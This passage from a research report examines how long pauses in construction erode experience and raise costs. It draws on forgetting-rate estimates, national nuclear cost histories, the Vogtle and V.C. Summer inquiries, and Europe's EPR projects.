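Knowledge of this kind could help limit how far a paused industry's costs rise. A plant whose lessons are recorded in its tools and procedures can replace many workers cheaply, at least while it is running. But the second shift joined a working factory with experienced colleagues on site. A crew that reopened a closed plant might have nobody to explain why a machine had an odd setting, even if the equipment had been maintained.

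### From slow years to lost decades

The table converts the estimates to annual losses. The figures for parts suppliers measure lost quality gains rather than lost experience, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Work studied | Share kept | Lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime ships and service franchises, early estimates | 75–85% a month | 86–97% |
| Liberty ships, estimate from archival records | No single figure | Much less, possibly none |
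| L-1011, partial carryover between versions | 96% a month | 39% |
| L-1011, full carryover between versions | 95.2% a month | 45% |
| Ambulance companies, all experience | 69.9% a quarter | 76% |
| Ambulance companies, paramedics who stayed | 77.1% a quarter | 65% |
| Car-part suppliers, gains from production | 84% a year | 16% |
| Car-part suppliers, gains from improvement projects | 87% a year | 13% |

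None of these rates comes from an industry that stopped work for years. Lockheed completed four L-1011s even in its slowest year, the ambulance companies kept answering calls, and the strikes that Kleiner and his co-authors examined ended with the same firms still in business. Applying the rates to a thirty-year halt means extrapolating far beyond the data. Over that long a halt, Benkard's estimates give an absurd result, as the simple formula without a floor does. The next L-1011 would take about ten thousand times as much labor as the last one before the halt, although the first ever built took only about six times as much as the one that took the least.

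Benkard tested whether the forgetting rate varies over time and found little evidence that it does, but his data cover only 14 years of continuous production. Estimates from short slowdowns may overstate long-run losses if the most fragile skills are lost first. For example, a firm might lose its speed within months but keep its basic methods for decades.

Evidence from short slowdowns may also understate the harm of long halts. When Lockheed cut jobs, its seniority rules protected the longest-serving workers, who could teach others when orders returned. In a long halt those workers leave too, and the plant may also lose the tools that embody what it has learned. A pause of a year or two could plausibly cause a substantial loss of experience in labor-intensive work with high turnover, though the dispute over the L-1011 leaves the size of that loss uncertain. If a pause lasts several decades,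 the rate of loss in the first year matters much less than whether anyone keeps the tools, the records and a few people who know how to use them.

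## Nuclear construction costs in continuous and interrupted national programs

Nuclear power offers evidence on long pauses because some countries stopped building reactors for decades while others carried on. If pauses make reactors expensive, the countries that carried on should have lower and steadier costs. South Korea, Japan and China broadly fit this expectation. But American and French costs rose steeply while both countries were still building, so pauses can't be the only cause of high costs.

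Most comparisons use overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if built at once, without interest during construction. This removes differences in financing but also leaves out much of the cost of delay. If a builder spends at an even rate, interest adds about 11 percent to the overnight cost of a six-year project financed at 3.5 percent a year, and about 51 percent for a ten-year project financed at 8 percent.

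### American costs before and after the gap

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman worked out what electricity from 99 American reactors cost as it left each plant, in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, took their American construction costs from this work. In 2010 euros, overnight cost rose from €600 per kilowatt of capacity at Turkey Point 3, completed in 1972, to €8,500 at Shoreham, completed in 1989. Construction also slowed. Plants finished in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months, but by the late 1970s the same reactor types routinely needed 150 to 200, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

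Much of the rise in costs came before any gap in construction. Utilities were still starting reactors in 1978, and the energy researcher Shangwei Liu pointed out in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that costs had begun to climb before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115 percent, meaning that cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also found that costs rose with repetition in each of the four standard designs that utilities had built most, and that in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

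Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, made up 72 percent of the cost increase for one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987, according to a comparison of itemized accounts. The amount of steel and concrete that crews installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in the construction industry as a whole. Craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed. Crews also had to redo work that failed inspection or no longer matched the designs, which kept changing to meet new safety rules.

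Idle crews and rework at a restarted project are weak evidence that the industry lost skill during the pause, unless these problems are clearly worse than they were before it. The American industry had the same problems even when its recent building experience was at its greatest.

Eash-Gates and colleagues could compare costs across the long American gap for one component, the containment building, which is the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and 80 percent of the increase came after 1987. The largest contributor to that later increase was the AP1000's steel shell, which is five times as thick as in the older design. Someone who simply compared costs before and after the gap would attribute the added cost of this shell to the pause.

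Labor productivity, however, fell across the gap. In the years after Three Mile Island, crews installed steel and concrete two to three times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews were three to four times slower than the guidelines for steel and eight to thirteen times slower for concrete. Eash-Gates and colleagues list gaps in skills and training among the possible causes, along with extra quality checks on the AP1000's prefabricated modules. The slower concrete work is probably the clearest sign of lost skill in the American cost data, but nobody has separated the effect of lost skill from that of the new design.

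### France's standardized program

France had most of the advantages that the United States lacked. Its national utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of a few standard types between 1971 and 1999, under stable regulation. Even so, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones.

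EDF had not published costs for individual reactors, so Grubler estimated them by dividing its total construction spending each year among the reactors under way, using their start and finish dates and an assumed pattern of spending. The estimated cost rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 14,500 for the last four reactors, in 1998 francs. When he varied his assumptions, the cost rose by a factor of 3 to 4.2.

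Construction times suggest that design changes did much of the harm. EDF's three series of 900-megawatt reactors, 34 units in all, took an average of 63, 65 and 67 months to build. The first 1,300-megawatt series took 78 months, a version with more French engineering took 90, and the entirely French N4 design took 126. Grubler attributed much of the cost increase to larger reactors and to departures from the proven Westinghouse design. He also noted that France had ordered more reactors than it needed, and that after 1981 builders stretched out their schedules to keep their workers and factories in practice, which added to the reactors' cost.

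Grubler may have overstated the rise. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used actual construction costs published by the French Court of Auditors in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012), and put the average increase at 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent on Grubler's estimates. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained data on engineering costs from EDF and still found that overnight cost more than doubled, from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000.

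Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs fell with experience within a single type of French reactor. This is hard to establish from their data because EDF built larger reactors as it gained experience, and an ordinary regression could not separate the two effects.

### The disputed record of South Korea

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs had risen much less in many countries than in the United States, and in some they had fallen. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend", contrary to many critics who had argued from the American and French histories that reactors inevitably become more expensive as a country builds more of them.

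South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where construction costs fell continuously, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. South Korea first imported large foreign reactors and later developed its own design. A single utility designs, builds and operates all of its plants.

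Koomey and colleagues replied that the data contradicted the study's conclusion. By their reading, costs had risen since the 1970s in every country except South Korea. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. They also argued that the early American demonstration reactors, whose costs fell, were too small to be a good guide to modern plants, and that leaving out interest hid the cost of longer construction. They objected, too, that nobody could check the results because the dataset was not public. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but the Korean figures are still unaudited.

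Construction times are easier to verify than costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel calculated averages of 4.1 years for Japan, 4.9 for South Korea, 6.5 for France and 9.3 for the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Japanese costs were stable between 1980 and 2011. They also note that cost and construction time tend to rise together, so the short schedules in Japan and South Korea make the reported costs more believable.

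### Practice and suppliers in China

China now has the most important continuous program, since most countries stopped building after the 1990s. At the end of 2025 it had about 62 gigawatts of operating reactors and another 43 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since.

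Liu explained in his talk that China has no audited public accounts of reactor costs, so he gathered total investment figures from environmental assessments, news reports, industry reports, statistical yearbooks and interviews. He removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 percent, adjusted the results to 2020 prices and converted them to dollars. He estimated current costs at $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt, compared with about $15,000 at Vogtle. Liu and colleagues advise caution with such comparisons because exchange rates and inflation differ between countries. But even a large conversion error would leave a wide gap.

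Liu found little evidence that continuous building lowered Chinese costs by giving crews more practice. One of the country's two main older designs showed no statistically significant learning. The other got cheaper with repetition, but over the same period its plants used more Chinese parts and grew from two units per site to four and then six. Construction firms put up the buildings faster as they gained experience, while installation firms took longer to fit the equipment, which was growing more complex.

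Domestic suppliers seem to have mattered more. Plants with a larger share of Chinese content had lower overnight costs, and some Chinese-made parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imports. These savings may still be a benefit of continuity. Liu and colleagues argue that a large and growing electricity market made future demand certain, which encouraged companies to invest in nuclear supply chains and workers. If so, a long halt in China would do more damage by driving out suppliers than by eroding crews' skills.

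The table compares the five programs. The euro and dollar figures are in prices from different years, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Price basis | Average construction time | Source of cost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | €600 (1972) to €8,500 (1989) | 2010 euros | 9.3 years | Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel |
| France | €920 (1980) to €2,200 (2000) | 2010 euros | 6.5 years | Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel |
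| South Korea | Continuous decline | Trend only | 4.9 years | Breakthrough Institute |
| Japan | Stable from 1980 to 2011 | Trend only | 4.1 years | Eash-Gates and colleagues |
| China | $1,800 to $2,500 (recent plants) | 2020 dollars | 5 to 6 years | Liu |

### Separating continuity from other advantages

Comparing plants within a country is more informative than comparing the five national averages, because the countries differ in too many ways to isolate what makes reactors cheap. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used data on American and French reactors to test whether the effect of experience depends on which firm gained it and on which model. They found that costs fell only when the same firm managed construction of the same model again. Experience with other models lengthened construction. Other things being equal, plants were also about 23 percent cheaper when the utility managed construction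 itself.

These results may explain why repeated designs became more expensive in the United States. Different firms often built them, and plants with the same reactor could differ in many other ways.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that a builder's second unit costs 12.4 percent less than its first. This looks slightly too high, because in their model a 1 percent increase in experience cuts cost by 0.124 percent, which implies a learning rate of about 8 percent for each doubling of experience. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, reports a range of 2 to 15 percent for past fission plants in different countries, which includes this rate, although some researchers have found negative rates.

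At a learning rate of 8 percent, losing experience can raise costs only by a limited amount. The most experienced builder in the data had completed 14 reactors of a single model, and losing all of that experience would raise its costs by about 40 percent. That increase could deter buyers, but it is small compared with the fourteenfold rise between Turkey Point and Shoreham. The estimate excludes the cost of replacing suppliers that have closed.

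The benefit of putting several units on one site is harder to measure because, in China, sites grew larger just as domestic parts were replacing imports. Liu found that the second unit at a Chinese site usually took about as long to build as the first, so any saving probably came from sharing equipment and facilities rather than from faster work.

Liu reports that a reactor of the same Chinese design costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and about twice as much when exported to Pakistan. The exporter's experience evidently doesn't guarantee low costs abroad. Low wages can't be the whole explanation for China's lower costs, because wages in Pakistan are lower still. Local suppliers and infrastructure are more likely reasons, though a single export market is limited evidence.

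State financing has little direct effect on these comparisons, because overnight cost excludes interest. Chinese nuclear companies borrow at about 3 to 4 percent. According to Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, they also benefit from tax rebates and long-term power contracts. This support makes reactors more affordable and helps keep orders coming, so it may be one reason China has built reactors continuously.

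Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the increase in U.S. containment costs between 1976 and 2017 to safety oversight that interfered with work on site. They could not isolate every indirect effect of safety rules, so the full share may be larger. But costs doubled in France even though regulation there was stable.

The data therefore partly separate the effect of continuity from that of repeated work by the same builder, and accounting can remove the effect of cheap loans. The effects of domestic suppliers, stable rules and large batches of identical reactors are much harder to separate from continuity. China builds reactors in batches of six to ten, according to New Kerala's *China's Nuclear Capacity Soars 87% in a Decade with Standardized Building Strategy* (2026). Without steady demand, no country could build in such batches, and suppliers would have little reason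 to invest.

### When high costs cause the stop

Cost also affects whether a country keeps building. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that the United States stopped building because, after the Three Mile Island accident, costs and delays soared at plants already under construction. Koomey and colleagues think the problems began earlier and note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. Either way, high costs came before the pause in construction. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found a similar pattern across seven countries, where costs began to rise rapidly and deployment stalled in the late 1960s and 1970s.

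Comparing countries that stopped building reactors with countries that continued will tend to exaggerate the harm of stopping, because some of those that stopped already had expensive reactors. South Korea and China may have kept building partly because their reactors were cheap. A halt could still raise costs and so discourage further construction, but national averages cannot show how much it added to costs that were already high.

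France is a somewhat better test because it probably stopped building for a different reason. By 2000 its reactors supplied about three-quarters of its electricity, so it had little need for more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the cost of the last reactor it built before the pause at €1,250 per kilowatt. By 2012 the expected cost of Flamanville 3, begun in 2007, was almost three times as high. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) reported that recent projects in its member countries had served to rebuild supply chains after a long hiatus, so the pause plausibly accounts for part of the increase.

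Large overruns are also common in industries that never paused. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) cites a study of 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007, which cost on average 96 percent more than planned. Forecasts did not improve over the decades. Flamanville 3 was also the first French reactor of a new design, the EPR. China had been building reactors steadily for years when it built the same design at Taishan, and the final cost was still about 70 percent above the initial estimate.

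## What the inquiries into Vogtle and V.C. Summer found

Investigators at the two American AP1000 projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, walked the sites, interviewed managers and read the schedules. This let them study why reactors became expensive, which national averages rarely show. They largely agree on what went wrong but disagree about how much of it to blame on the long gap in American reactor construction, partly because the answer helped decide who would pay.

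### From approval to completion

When Georgia approved two new reactors at Vogtle in 2009, they were expected to cost $14 billion and start up in 2016 and 2017. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), by engineers who monitored the project for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, describes the assumptions behind such estimates. Utilities had applied to build 14 AP1000 reactors at seven sites, and the estimates assumed that these projects would share the costs of engineering and of a factory for prefabricated sections, called modules, and that a qualified nuclear workforce would be available. But utilities began to suspend or withdraw their applications in 2013, and by August 2017 only Vogtle was left.

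Owners and contractors were fighting before crews poured the first nuclear-grade concrete in 2013. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit over $58 million in excavation charges and an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals. In 2015 Westinghouse bought out its construction partner at Vogtle. Kozeracki and colleagues point out that this made the reactor's designer responsible for construction and project management too, which require different expertise. Westinghouse had to absorb the overruns under its fixed-price contract, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Toshiba, which had bought Westinghouse for $5.4 billion in 2006, was left with billions of dollars in liabilities, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy.

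On July 31, 2017, the owners of V.C. Summer stopped work after spending $9 billion. Five weeks later, the state's governor released a confidential assessment of the project over the objections of one owner's lawyers, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*. The assessment was Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016). Bechtel, a large construction company, had sent a team to the site in the fall of 2015, so the owners had known its findings for well over a year.

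Vogtle's owners kept building. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the largest owner, Georgia Power, took over management and hired Bechtel to run construction. The budget rose to about $26 billion. Unit 3 entered commercial operation on July 31, 2023, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024 (Axios, *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations*, 2024). Both were about seven years late. Kozeracki and colleagues put the final cost at about $32 billion, including financing. An MIT study, *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (Shirvan, 2024), put it at about $35 billion. Both figures are approximate because they are scaled up from Georgia Power's costs for its 45.7 percent share of the project.

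### Unfinished drawings and late modules

When Bechtel's team arrived at V.C. Summer, more than 1,000 engineering drawings were on hold, and crews often couldn't build what the finished drawings showed. Some instruction packets for concrete work had twice as many pages of design changes as pages of drawings. Between 20 and 30 percent of the pipe sections delivered to the site needed rework. Kozeracki and colleagues likewise put incomplete design first among the causes of Vogtle's overruns, and they advise future builders to finish at least 90 percent of a design before they start.

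American builders had also started construction before finishing the design during the previous boom, so doing it again may not have been a simple management failure. Bechtel described the normal practice then as building while engineering continued, usually a step ahead of the crews. Builders had a say in the design, and engineers on site had the authority to settle many problems themselves. At V.C. Summer, by contrast, a design engineer had to rule on every metal stud bent by more than 15 degrees. Experienced builders working under flexible rules could apparently work from unfinished drawings for less than the AP1000 projects cost, although frequent redesign was expensive in the 1970s too.

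Regulators had licensed older plants in two steps, one for construction and one for operation. Vogtle was the first plant to use a newer process that grants both permissions at once, based on a final design. Because the design was still changing, the project needed 188 license amendments. The regulatory change and a management decision made each other's effects worse, and lost experience was at most a minor factor.

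The modules were supposed to save money by moving work from the construction site into a factory. The main factory, in Louisiana, belonged to Shaw, the inexperienced fabricator Westinghouse had chosen, and it struggled to maintain nuclear-grade quality, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Modules arrived late, incomplete or both. Shaw wasn't always to blame, because fabricators sometimes received unfinished designs that later changed, or designs that nobody could realistically build. Other modules stayed in the factory because their quality paperwork was missing.

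Site managers eventually resorted to having modules shipped unfinished. At V.C. Summer, they set one large module into its building in May 2014 with up to half of its assembly still to do. Crews were still working on it 17 months later, in cramped conditions and without the lifts and lighting of the assembly hall. Fortune (2023) listed the modules among Vogtle's main unfulfilled promises.

Much of this was first-of-a-kind cost, since the older plants had used far fewer modules and the industry had little module-building skill to lose. But the pause in construction probably contributed to the trouble with nuclear quality standards. If the industry had kept building, it would probably have had fabricators who already knew the standards, and Westinghouse would have had less reason to pick a newcomer.

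### Too few experienced people

V.C. Summer's builders tried to bring back the people who had built the last generation of reactors. Many of these veterans were in their 70s, and Bechtel noted that the job suited people who could be on their feet all day. Turnover among supervisors, engineers and other staff outside the manual trades exceeded 17 percent a year. Five construction managers had already overseen Unit 2's reactor buildings. Craft workers were also scarce. The project could not hire enough ironworkers, so it trained 13 of its laborers to do the work. At its peak it would need more than 900 pipefitters and 700 electricians.

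These details are the most direct evidence of lost experience in any of the inquiries. But the same workers would have been slow in almost any case, because conditions at the site kept them from working. Crews took about an hour to begin each morning, while foremen collected their packets of instructions and workers signed safety bulletins. If someone had changed a packet overnight, the crew waited for an engineer to update it. Many people worked 58 hours a week for months, though studies cited by Bechtel suggest that people on such a schedule get no more done than in a 40-hour week. The site employed 1,100 craft workers in supporting jobs and only 800 in direct construction. Workers were completing 0.5 percent of the project a month, half the rate the schedule required.

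Bechtel stood to gain from some of its advice, since it sells the kind of construction management it found lacking. Its account of the labor problems is still credible because Vogtle had similar ones. Kozeracki and colleagues report that shortages in key trades forced managers there to hire inexperienced workers, and that half the electricians left between Unit 3 and Unit 4. The Vogtle Monitoring Group found absenteeism at four times the industry norm.

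### The dispute over the last $4 billion

After the bankruptcy, Georgia's regulator let Vogtle continue based on a construction cost of $17.1 billion, before financing, and start dates in November 2021 and November 2022. The project went about $4 billion over that figure. Under Georgia law, a utility can charge its customers for spending above the approved amount only if it shows the spending was reasonable and prudent. Georgia Power therefore had a financial reason to blame conditions it could not control, such as the long gap in reactor construction.

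*Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs*, by two consultants the company hired, argued that Vogtle faced "first-in-a-while" risks as well as first-of-a-kind ones. Nuclear construction had been dormant, so qualified workers and suppliers were scarce, and nobody had recent American data for forecasting how fast crews would work. The consultants judged the company's decisions prudent, including choosing an aggressive schedule, because each month saved would have been worth $90 million to $100 million.

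The Vogtle Monitoring Group blamed that schedule for most of the trouble. It concluded that the approved dates were never achievable and that managers made the delays worse by trying to meet them. For example, electricians pulled single cables to individual components so that testing could begin early. When they later pulled the rest, they often damaged the first cable and had to reopen sealed penetrations. Managers also added workers before they had enough work ready, which left crews idle for thousands of hours. From January 2021 through February 2022 the project spent $2.6 billion, yet the estimated cost of finishing it rose by $0.2 billion.

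The most expensive mistakes were repeated breaches of a standard that requires builders to keep safety-related cables apart from other equipment, so that a fire or earthquake can't disable both. Inspectors found the breaches late because managers had put off the inspections. By March 2022, more than 25,000 electrical inspection reports were incomplete. The monitors classed this as bad management because nobody had trained the engineers, supervisors, electricians and inspectors in the standard early enough. But electricians who had spent the previous decade on reactor sites would have needed much less training. Miller and Skaggs agreed with Georgia Power's decision not to charge customers for these errors.

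Both sides accept that experienced workers were scarce. They disagree about whether competent managers should have planned for the shortage. That question matters a great deal for customers' bills but much less for judging whether a pause erodes skill. Georgia Power asked to recover $8.826 billion and settled with the regulator's staff for $7.562 billion.

Some of the bad management may have been a result of the pause. Southern Nuclear had managed refueling outages well, but these last only weeks, and the monitors noted that an overoptimistic schedule does far less harm in such a short job. Bechtel similarly criticized managers at V.C. Summer for holding daily progress meetings that suited an outage and kept supervisors away from the work. After decades of running reactors rather than building them, American managers may have used the methods they knew.

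The high test-failure rates at Vogtle are harder to classify. Between 40 and 80 percent of components failed their tests, depending on the period. The monitors suspected that many had deteriorated from poor maintenance in storage or after installation. If so, delay and the bankruptcy caused the failures more than unskilled assembly did.

The pandemic explains relatively little. Vogtle had recorded as many as 2,800 positive cases by December 2021, and absences slowed all parts of the work. But Georgia Power itself estimated that the pandemic added at most about $200 million to its share of the cost and four months to the schedule. If the other owners' costs rose in proportion, the total was about $440 million, or roughly a tenth of the last $4 billion.

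### Putting numbers on the causes

Shirvan estimated how much each problem added to Vogtle's overnight cost from how much the next AP1000 could save by avoiding it. Vogtle cost about $15,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, and he expects the next pair of reactors at the same site to cost $8,300. The table breaks down the difference, though its figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The last column is a judgment based on the inquiries and differs in places from Shirvan's grouping.

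| Source of extra cost | Dollars per kilowatt | Most likely category |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the new licensing process | 1,600 | Regulatory change, worsened by the unfinished design |
| Inexperienced workforce | 1,500 | Mostly lost experience |
| Starting with an unfinished design | 1,000 | Management failure |
| Immature supply chain | 700 | Lost experience and first-of-a-kind cost |
| Ordinary learning from the first units | 700 | First-of-a-kind cost |
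| Owner's extra training and oversight | 600 | First-of-a-kind cost and delay |
| Replacing the bankrupt lead contractor | 500 | Contract failure |

In his summary, Shirvan says that fixing the lack of experienced personnel would save the most, although his itemized figures show slightly larger savings from licensing. The estimates also overlap, because fixing one delay saves little if another would have held up the same work. He warns that they are valid only when added together.

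The workforce and supply-chain items come to $2,200 per kilowatt, or about 15 percent of Vogtle's cost. This figure probably understates the damage from lost experience, because it includes only costs that the next project would avoid. Shirvan estimates that the original contractor spent an extra $4,000 per kilowatt on construction services and $2,000 on procurement. Together these make up 40 percent of the total cost, but they also include the effects of design changes and poor planning. The pause's direct share of the cost is therefore plausibly between 15 and 40 percent, and nobody has narrowed that range further.

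Forsyth and colleagues divided overruns among the parties to a project. They modeled the difference between two standard cost estimates for American reactors entering service in 1987, one for a well-run project and one for a typical project. The well-run plant had an overnight cost of $1.456 billion and took 72 months to build, while the typical one cost $2.529 billion and took 98 months. They did not analyze Vogtle itself, but they used its labor record as an input. Its crews had spent 1.3 to 1.4 hours for each hour of planned work completed, so the model assumed that workers on the typical project were 75 percent as productive as those on the well-run one.

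In the model, rework caused 48 percent of the extra cost, low productivity 30 percent, additional interest 18 percent and late supplies 4 percent. Designers and managers were responsible for 41 percent of the extra cost, construction subcontractors for 26 percent, the regulator for 22 percent and equipment suppliers for 11 percent. The suppliers caused 40 percent of the delay, but late parts added little to the cost, partly because the model assumes an interest rate of only 4 percent.

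The shares depend heavily on such assumptions. If subcontractors are of medium competence instead of medium to high, their share of the extra cost rises from 26 to 38 percent. The model also attributes all rework from incomplete designs to the regulator. That may be reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s, when new safety rules forced changes during construction, but at Vogtle the owners and contractors chose to start building before the design was finished.

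Even without the model, the two benchmarks show that American builders wasted a great deal of money before the pause. In 1987 a typical project cost 74 percent more than a well-run one.

### What Unit 4 gained from Unit 3

Vogtle provides the best direct test of relearning because the same organization built two nearly identical reactors there in close succession. Kozeracki and colleagues cite reports that Unit 4 was about 30 percent more efficient to build than Unit 3 and about 20 percent cheaper. Requests for engineering help fell by about half. The final stages, which include tests that heat and pressurize the plant before fuel is loaded, took far less time.

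| Stage | Unit 3 (days) | Unit 4 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold pressure test to start of hot tests | 191 | 103 |
| Hot tests | 94 | 42 |
| End of hot tests to the regulator's clearance for fuel | 371 | 88 |
| Clearance to fuel loading | 71 | 20 |
| Fuel loading to heat-up | 56 | 35 |
| Total | 783 | 288 |

The Vogtle Monitoring Group says the industry usually takes six months to get from the start of hot tests to fuel loading. Unit 3 took about 18 months and Unit 4 about five. At least in this phase, the workforce went from being much slower than the historical norm to slightly faster on its second attempt.

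Unit 4 improved even though half of the electricians had left, so the project must have kept much of what it learned somewhere other than in individual electricians' memories. Southern Company credits better work packages, staffing plans and schedules, as well as improvements by some suppliers and its replacement of others. This resembles the car plant where the second shift quickly matched the first.

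A 20 percent saving on a second unit is much larger than the learning rate of about 8 percent that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model implies for reactors, and factors other than practice probably contributed. The units shared infrastructure, which makes their costs hard to separate. Unit 3 went through its hot tests in 2021, during the pandemic, and Unit 4 in 2023. The monitors also found that managers had corrected many of their worst practices by the time they finished Unit 4, including testing systems that were only partly built. Some of the saving therefore came from correcting mistakes that a better-run project would not have made on Unit 3.

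The result is still evidence that skills lost during a long pause can be regained. It also shows that regaining them can be expensive, because Vogtle's owners had to pay for Unit 3 to do so.

### The first AP1000s in China

China's first four AP1000s also finished late, although Chinese crews had been building reactors steadily. Shirvan reports that construction times for the first units in China and the United States were within a year of each other, and that productivity on most tasks was of the same order. This suggests that building continuously did little to help China avoid the problems of a new design.

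The comparison with China supports the case for continuous building somewhat more strongly than it first appears. China started three to four years before Vogtle, so the American builders could have learned from Chinese mistakes, yet they took longer. How much they could have learned is uncertain, because Miller and Skaggs point out that Chinese owners had changed some modules to suit local manufacturers and that the plants differed outside the reactor building. Westinghouse was also trying to support eight first-of-a-kind reactors in the two countries at once, which may have delayed all of them.

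The countries diverged more clearly afterward. In 2022 China approved six more AP1000s, and by mid-2024 the new series was keeping to a 60-month schedule. At one site, builders installed the reactor vessel 18 months after construction began, twice as fast as in any earlier AP1000. China had gone about 12 years without starting to build an AP1000, but its crews and suppliers had worked on other reactors in the meantime. They also had a finished design, which would have helped American builders too.

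### What forecasts for the next AP1000 assume

Vogtle trained more than 30,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy. When Unit 4 started up in April 2024, they had no other American AP1000 site to move to. Kozeracki and colleagues recommended recruiting back people who had left the industry, and plans to finish V.C. Summer could give some of them nuclear work again. Two years after Unit 4 started up, the crews would have lost about half of what they had learned if experience fades by 30 percent a year, but only about a tenth if it fades by 5 percent a year.

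Shirvan allowed for some of this. He expects that more than half of the inefficiencies would disappear if the same workers built the next AP1000 from the detailed plans that now exist, but he lowered his estimate of the savings because contractors and crews would change. He estimates that two more reactors at Vogtle would cost $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt. The upper figure includes a 25 percent contingency for problems with labor and supplies. At a new site, the range is $9,300 to $11,625. Construction would take 80 to 96 months.

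Kozeracki and colleagues use $8,300 per kilowatt as the expected cost of the next pair of reactors, and six years as the construction time. That cost leaves out the contingency and the extra expense of a new site, so a utility building elsewhere could pay 12 to 40 percent more even if Shirvan is right. It also assumes that the $1,500 per kilowatt Vogtle spent on an inexperienced workforce won't recur. If the next builder had to spend that again in full, the cost would rise 18 percent, to $9,800 per kilowatt.

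Shirvan expects electricity from the next pair of reactors at Vogtle to cost $78 to $97 per megawatt-hour over the plant's life, assuming tax credits and a federal loan guarantee. If construction went as badly as it did the first time, it would cost $147. Buyers who sign contracts based on the lower range are therefore relying largely on the industry having retained what it learned.

Larger batches would make that bet safer. Shirvan estimates that building four reactors together would lower the cost to $7,500 per kilowatt, and Kozeracki and colleagues consider 5 to 10 orders for one design the first step toward a lasting revival. The federal loans announced in June 2026 could cover parts for ten reactors, the upper end of that range. Early orders for parts would give suppliers a reason to invest, but they would do less to keep construction crews together, because most welders and electricians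 have no work on a reactor until its site is ready.

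## Inquiries into the first new reactors in Finland, France and Britain

Finland, France and Britain each returned to reactor building after a long gap, and each chose the European Pressurized Reactor (EPR), a large design that French and German companies had developed together in the 1990s. All three projects ran years late. China, which had never stopped building reactors, built two EPRs at Taishan during part of the same period. Comparing the European projects with Taishan gives a rough idea of how much of Europe's problems came from the gaps.

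Oedewald and Reiman, in *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, put Finland's gap at about thirty years, counting from when its previous reactor entered service. EDF had begun its previous French reactor in 1991, 16 years before Flamanville 3. Hinkley Point C, which EDF launched in 2016, is Britain's first new nuclear plant since the 1990s, according to the National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026).

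The table's earlier figures come from *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), an inquiry that EDF's chairman commissioned. The later ones come from *La filière EPR* (2025), by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, and from BSS's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). Price bases differ between rows. Hinkley's times run from the completion of the base slab and the others from the first concrete.

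| Plant | Planned time | Actual or forecast time | First estimate | Latest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 48 months | 210 months | €2.3 billion (builders' cost) | €9.5 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 54 months | 204 months to grid connection | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain (two units) | 78 months | 120 to 144 months | £18 billion | £35 billion |
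| Taishan, China (two units) | 52 months | 110 and 113 months | 60 billion yuan | 95 billion yuan |

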